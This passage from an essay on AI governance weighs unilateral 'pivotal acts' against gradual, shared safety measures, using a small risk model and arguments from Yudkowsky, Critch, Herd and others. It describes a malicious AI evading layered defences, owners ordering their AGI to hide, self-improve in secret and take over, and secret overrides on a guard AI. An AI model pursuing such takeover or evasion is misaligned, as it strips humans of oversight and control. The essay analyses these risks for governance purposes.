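Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. A stronger guard removes more of the outside risk but is more dangerous itself. In terms of a and e, he believes that if a guard is strong enough for e to be large, a is large too.

Even if he is right, a weak guard may still be worth having. If r is 20%, a guard that removes 1% of it passes the test as long as a is below about 0.25%. A program that reads logs and reports to a person could well pass. Such a guard isn't pivotal, but people can add more measures of the same modest kind.

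Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher who compared AI safety to the layered defences of a nuclear power plant, argues for roughly this. He would rather look for pressures that already push in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture and useful technical tools, than rely on a heroic act. He accepts that a heroic act can work, since a SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly would have prevented the disaster. He expects developers to want some alignment anyway because aligned systems perform better, but he doesn't claim that this incentive is enough by itself.

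Ten independent measures that each remove 20% of the remaining risk would bring the outside risk, r, from 20% down to about 2%. If each measure also had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk would be about 4%. But the measures may not be independent. If there is a one-in-four chance that the malicious AI is capable enough to get past all ten, r falls only to about 6.6%, and more measures of the same strength would barely reduce it further.

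Defenders of the pivotal act argue that even many plans that each sound somewhat helpful may not end the danger when combined. They also suspect that gradual plans look easier mainly because nobody has written them out in the same unpleasant detail. Kulveit replies that a crisp plan can also be a mistake if the tidy problem it solves is harder than the messy original.

### What planning the act does to everyone else

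So far r has been a fixed number that the guard's developer takes from the outside world. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects that the developer's own plans change r. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a company that intends to use its AI to shut down every other AI project by force, for example through sabotage, threats or media campaigns.

Rivals who hear of such a plan, perhaps from former employees, have reason to fear for their property and even their safety. They race to build a powerful system first and take more risks. The plan also damages the company that holds it, which has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As the staff grows, they start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Once they have a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*,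 Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AI against the company.

If planning the guard raises the outside risk from r to r′, the condition for deployment becomes

a < (r − (1 − e)r′)/(1 − (1 − e)r′).

Suppose r is 20% and a guard halves the outside risk. If the plan raises r′ to 30%, the limit on a drops from 11% to about 6%. If r′ reaches 40%, the limit is zero, because even a flawless guard would only cancel the risk the plan had added. Critch doesn't estimate the size of this effect. He also thought in 2022 that the successful AI companies did not have such plans.

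John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that listing the costs of a unilateral act doesn't show that aiming for a joint act would work better. He thought a unilateral attempt was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after rivals react. That means at least a hundred times more likely, so he must put the chance of a joint act at 1% or less. His evidence is that governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for rules. He considers this an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry depends on the research.

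The comparison is a reasonable warning about governments, but it isn't evidence of how well the unilateral route would go. Another commenter asked what the team would do the day after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would regard it as an enemy, so its AI would need to be able to defeat their armed forces, and the team would probably have to become a government itself. Wentworth suggested that an AI could use propaganda to avoid the confrontation. The commenter considered that another way of taking over the world, and doubted that an AI able to do it safely would be much easier to build than a fully Friendly one.

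### Sharing the work among institutions

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down a runaway AI. He supports developing emergency tools that disable hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he thinks AI developers should not plan or build them. Long before a company has a guard, it will probably have other surprising systems. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help write and enforce rules.

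Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territory. He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, without raising alarm that a single group is seizing control.

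Yudkowsky's reply is hostile but mostly fair. He asks who runs the emitters, how they monitor every computer, and what happens to a country that refuses. He thinks the proposal sounds milder than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. A network of institutions still has to enforce its decisions on people who disagree with them.

Other readers raised technical objections. People couldn't do that much monitoring, so computers would have to, and one reader argues that a system complex enough to recognise rogue AI, and open to constant updates, is also complex enough to hack. Another asks about false alarms and what the system would do if the suspect machine were in China or Russia. An emitter network that acted on evidence like that from the guard's first test, where one alarm in eleven was correct, would destroy ten harmless machines for each malicious one. Sharing the work therefore makes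 the decision more legitimate, but the emitters' operators still face the same problem of defining the threat.

Adam Scherlis, a commenter on Critch's earlier post, objects that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. He agrees that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm, but says its supporters have considered persuading global institutions and are more pessimistic about it. That seems right, and if so, a successful agreement on some smaller AI danger would be better evidence in this dispute than further argument.

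### If nobody acts

The strongest argument for deploying a guard comes from a scenario in which alignment succeeds. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because such AGIs are easier to build and partly because the people who run AI projects like power. If nobody stops others from building AGI, he argues, more and more people will own one that can improve itself, and sooner or later an owner will tell theirs to hide, improve itself in secret and take over.

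Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each owner gains by attacking first, although everyone would be better off at peace, and there is no later round in which to punish the attacker. He adds that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so whoever strikes first is likely to be among the worst owners.

Such an attack becomes much more likely as the number of owners grows. If each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering one, the chance that at least one does so is about 9% a year with nine owners and about 40% with fifty. The 1% is invented, but any constant rate gives the same pattern, and this pattern is the best argument for acting while there are few owners.

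One commenter saw a contradiction in holding both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. If an attacker can win by striking first, the commenter argued, a well-meaning group could win the same way, and if a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't suppress later rivals either. Herd accepted that the same abilities serve both purposes, but answered that an act can be possible and still be difficult and bloody, and that good people may put it off until somebody worse has acted.

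In his post, he also considers how the world might survive this standoff. It has survived a similar one over nuclear weapons so far, though with only nine nuclear states. A few AGI owners with similar values might act together. A loose coalition of AGIs might monitor everyone, but he doesn't know how to do this without reducing privacy. After the discussion, he thought a handful of AGIs under a few governments could coexist, but not indefinitely.

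### Who gives the orders

An obedient guard is only as safe as the people it obeys. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects machines of this kind to give their creators immense power and the pressure of an arms race to be hard to resist. He would welcome a long postponement until people could guarantee that the machines were safe, but thinks history gives little reason to count on one.

Making the guard correctable adds to the temptation, a moral hazard that Arbital warns of. Its developers build it to stop, change course and accept new orders without argument, and a would-be dictator wants a system with the same qualities.

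The risk *a* should include misuse as well as malfunction, and the risk of misuse accumulates with time. If *a* must stay under 11% and the chance of a catastrophic malfunction is 4%, about 7.4% is left for misuse. A 1% chance each year that the principal misuses the guard for its own ends would use that up in less than eight years. The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A lasting dictatorship kills fewer people than extinction, but a principal that didn't count it would judge its guard much safer than its subjects would.

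Goertzel conceded that installing a Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would install it without permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they did in 2011. He considered both conceivable. He responded to the worry that the developers might add a secret override by arguing that rivals who suspected one would probably capture and torture them for the password. That threat can deter the developers only until the Nanny is running, since afterwards it would protect whoever held the password. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is much better.

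A single developer is also a poor judge because, when several developers can each act alone, one mistake is enough to get a dangerous guard deployed. Suppose five companies each have a guard that is too dangerous to deploy, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe enough. If any one of them may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Requiring three of the five to agree cuts it to about 0.9%. But three sceptics can then also block a guard that the world needs.

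These considerations favour dividing the roles. The developer builds the guard but doesn't instruct it. A public body acts as its principal under written rules, and people appointed by different institutions hold the keys to the off switch. None of these parties should be able to approve a deployment alone, and owners of isolated sites need somewhere to appeal.

Consent is far easier to get for a small guard, because the owners of the 10,000 registered sites can read the order, sign up and later leave. A guard that hunts malicious AI everywhere acts against people who never agreed to it, including some in countries whose governments refused, and no arrangement of keys makes up for the missing consent.

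### Temporary measures

Most proposals promise that the guard is temporary. Richard Kennaway, replying to Althaus's post, calls this a standard pattern in politics, where the right time to repeal an emergency measure tends never to arrive. His example is Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

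The income tax is an uncomfortable example because it already has to be renewed every year, and renewal is the safeguard that a fixed-term guard relies on. A renewal requirement does not end a measure once people depend on it. After a few years under a guard, companies will have let their own security staff go, and any official who votes against renewal will take the blame for the next attack. The principal could decide in advance what would make the guard unnecessary, or require a larger majority at each renewal. It should also keep enough human staff to take over, since otherwise officials would have no real choice but to renew.

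A guard with no end date can keep whoever controls it in power. Banning only unauthorised research would fix Goertzel's handover problem, but the office that grants authorisation would then decide who may build the successor. It could favour its friends, or authorise nobody and stay in charge. Tegmark's Gatekeeper had no such office, and its goal alone blocked technology that people wanted. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or AIs chose not to bring it about. Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, takes up this suggestion and presents the Nanny as one way that could happen.

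### Where the proponents stand now

Researchers at MIRI, who did the most to develop the idea of a pivotal act, no longer recommend that anyone attempt one with an AI. Some of them used to favour acts that could be done without touching anyone else's property. In one version, an aligned AI would help people build fast computer copies of human brains, which would then work out how to build a fully aligned superintelligence. They now think alignment is too far from being solved for humanity to stake its survival on any such plan. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were campaigning for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Others want to pair such a ban with research on human enhancement, so that a later, more capable generation can work on alignment.

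They have changed their minds about the means far more than about the danger. If r is very high but nobody can bring a below the limit, the only remaining option is to lower r by treaty. This leaves little room to fall back on a guard if the treaty fails, because by the time everyone is sure it has failed, it may be too late for anything else.

Governments and human inspectors would have to enforce a treaty that rests on this reasoning, because a powerful AI that people can't align is no more trustworthy as a treaty inspector than in any other role. Herd, by contrast, hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, promise to share the benefits, and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Critch's proposed immune system would also leave much of the detection to machines. Neither proposal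 specifies what the enforcing system would be ordered to do.

An enforced moratorium would give people more time, but they disagree about how to use it. Herd would solve the remaining alignment problems and then launch a sovereign AI. Forethought's 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment and urges people to prepare now for a much wider range of disorienting changes. A guard that only stops malicious AI would leave nearly all of that preparation to people.

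Agreements and guards can still support each other. A treaty could supply a register of sites, a definition of what is forbidden and a principal with some claim to legitimacy, all of which the sample order had to assume. But an effective treaty would also lower r, which makes the standard for a guard stricter. An AI that reads inspection data and reports to human inspectors might meet that standard, which would be much harder to meet for an AI that can shut down data centres by itself.
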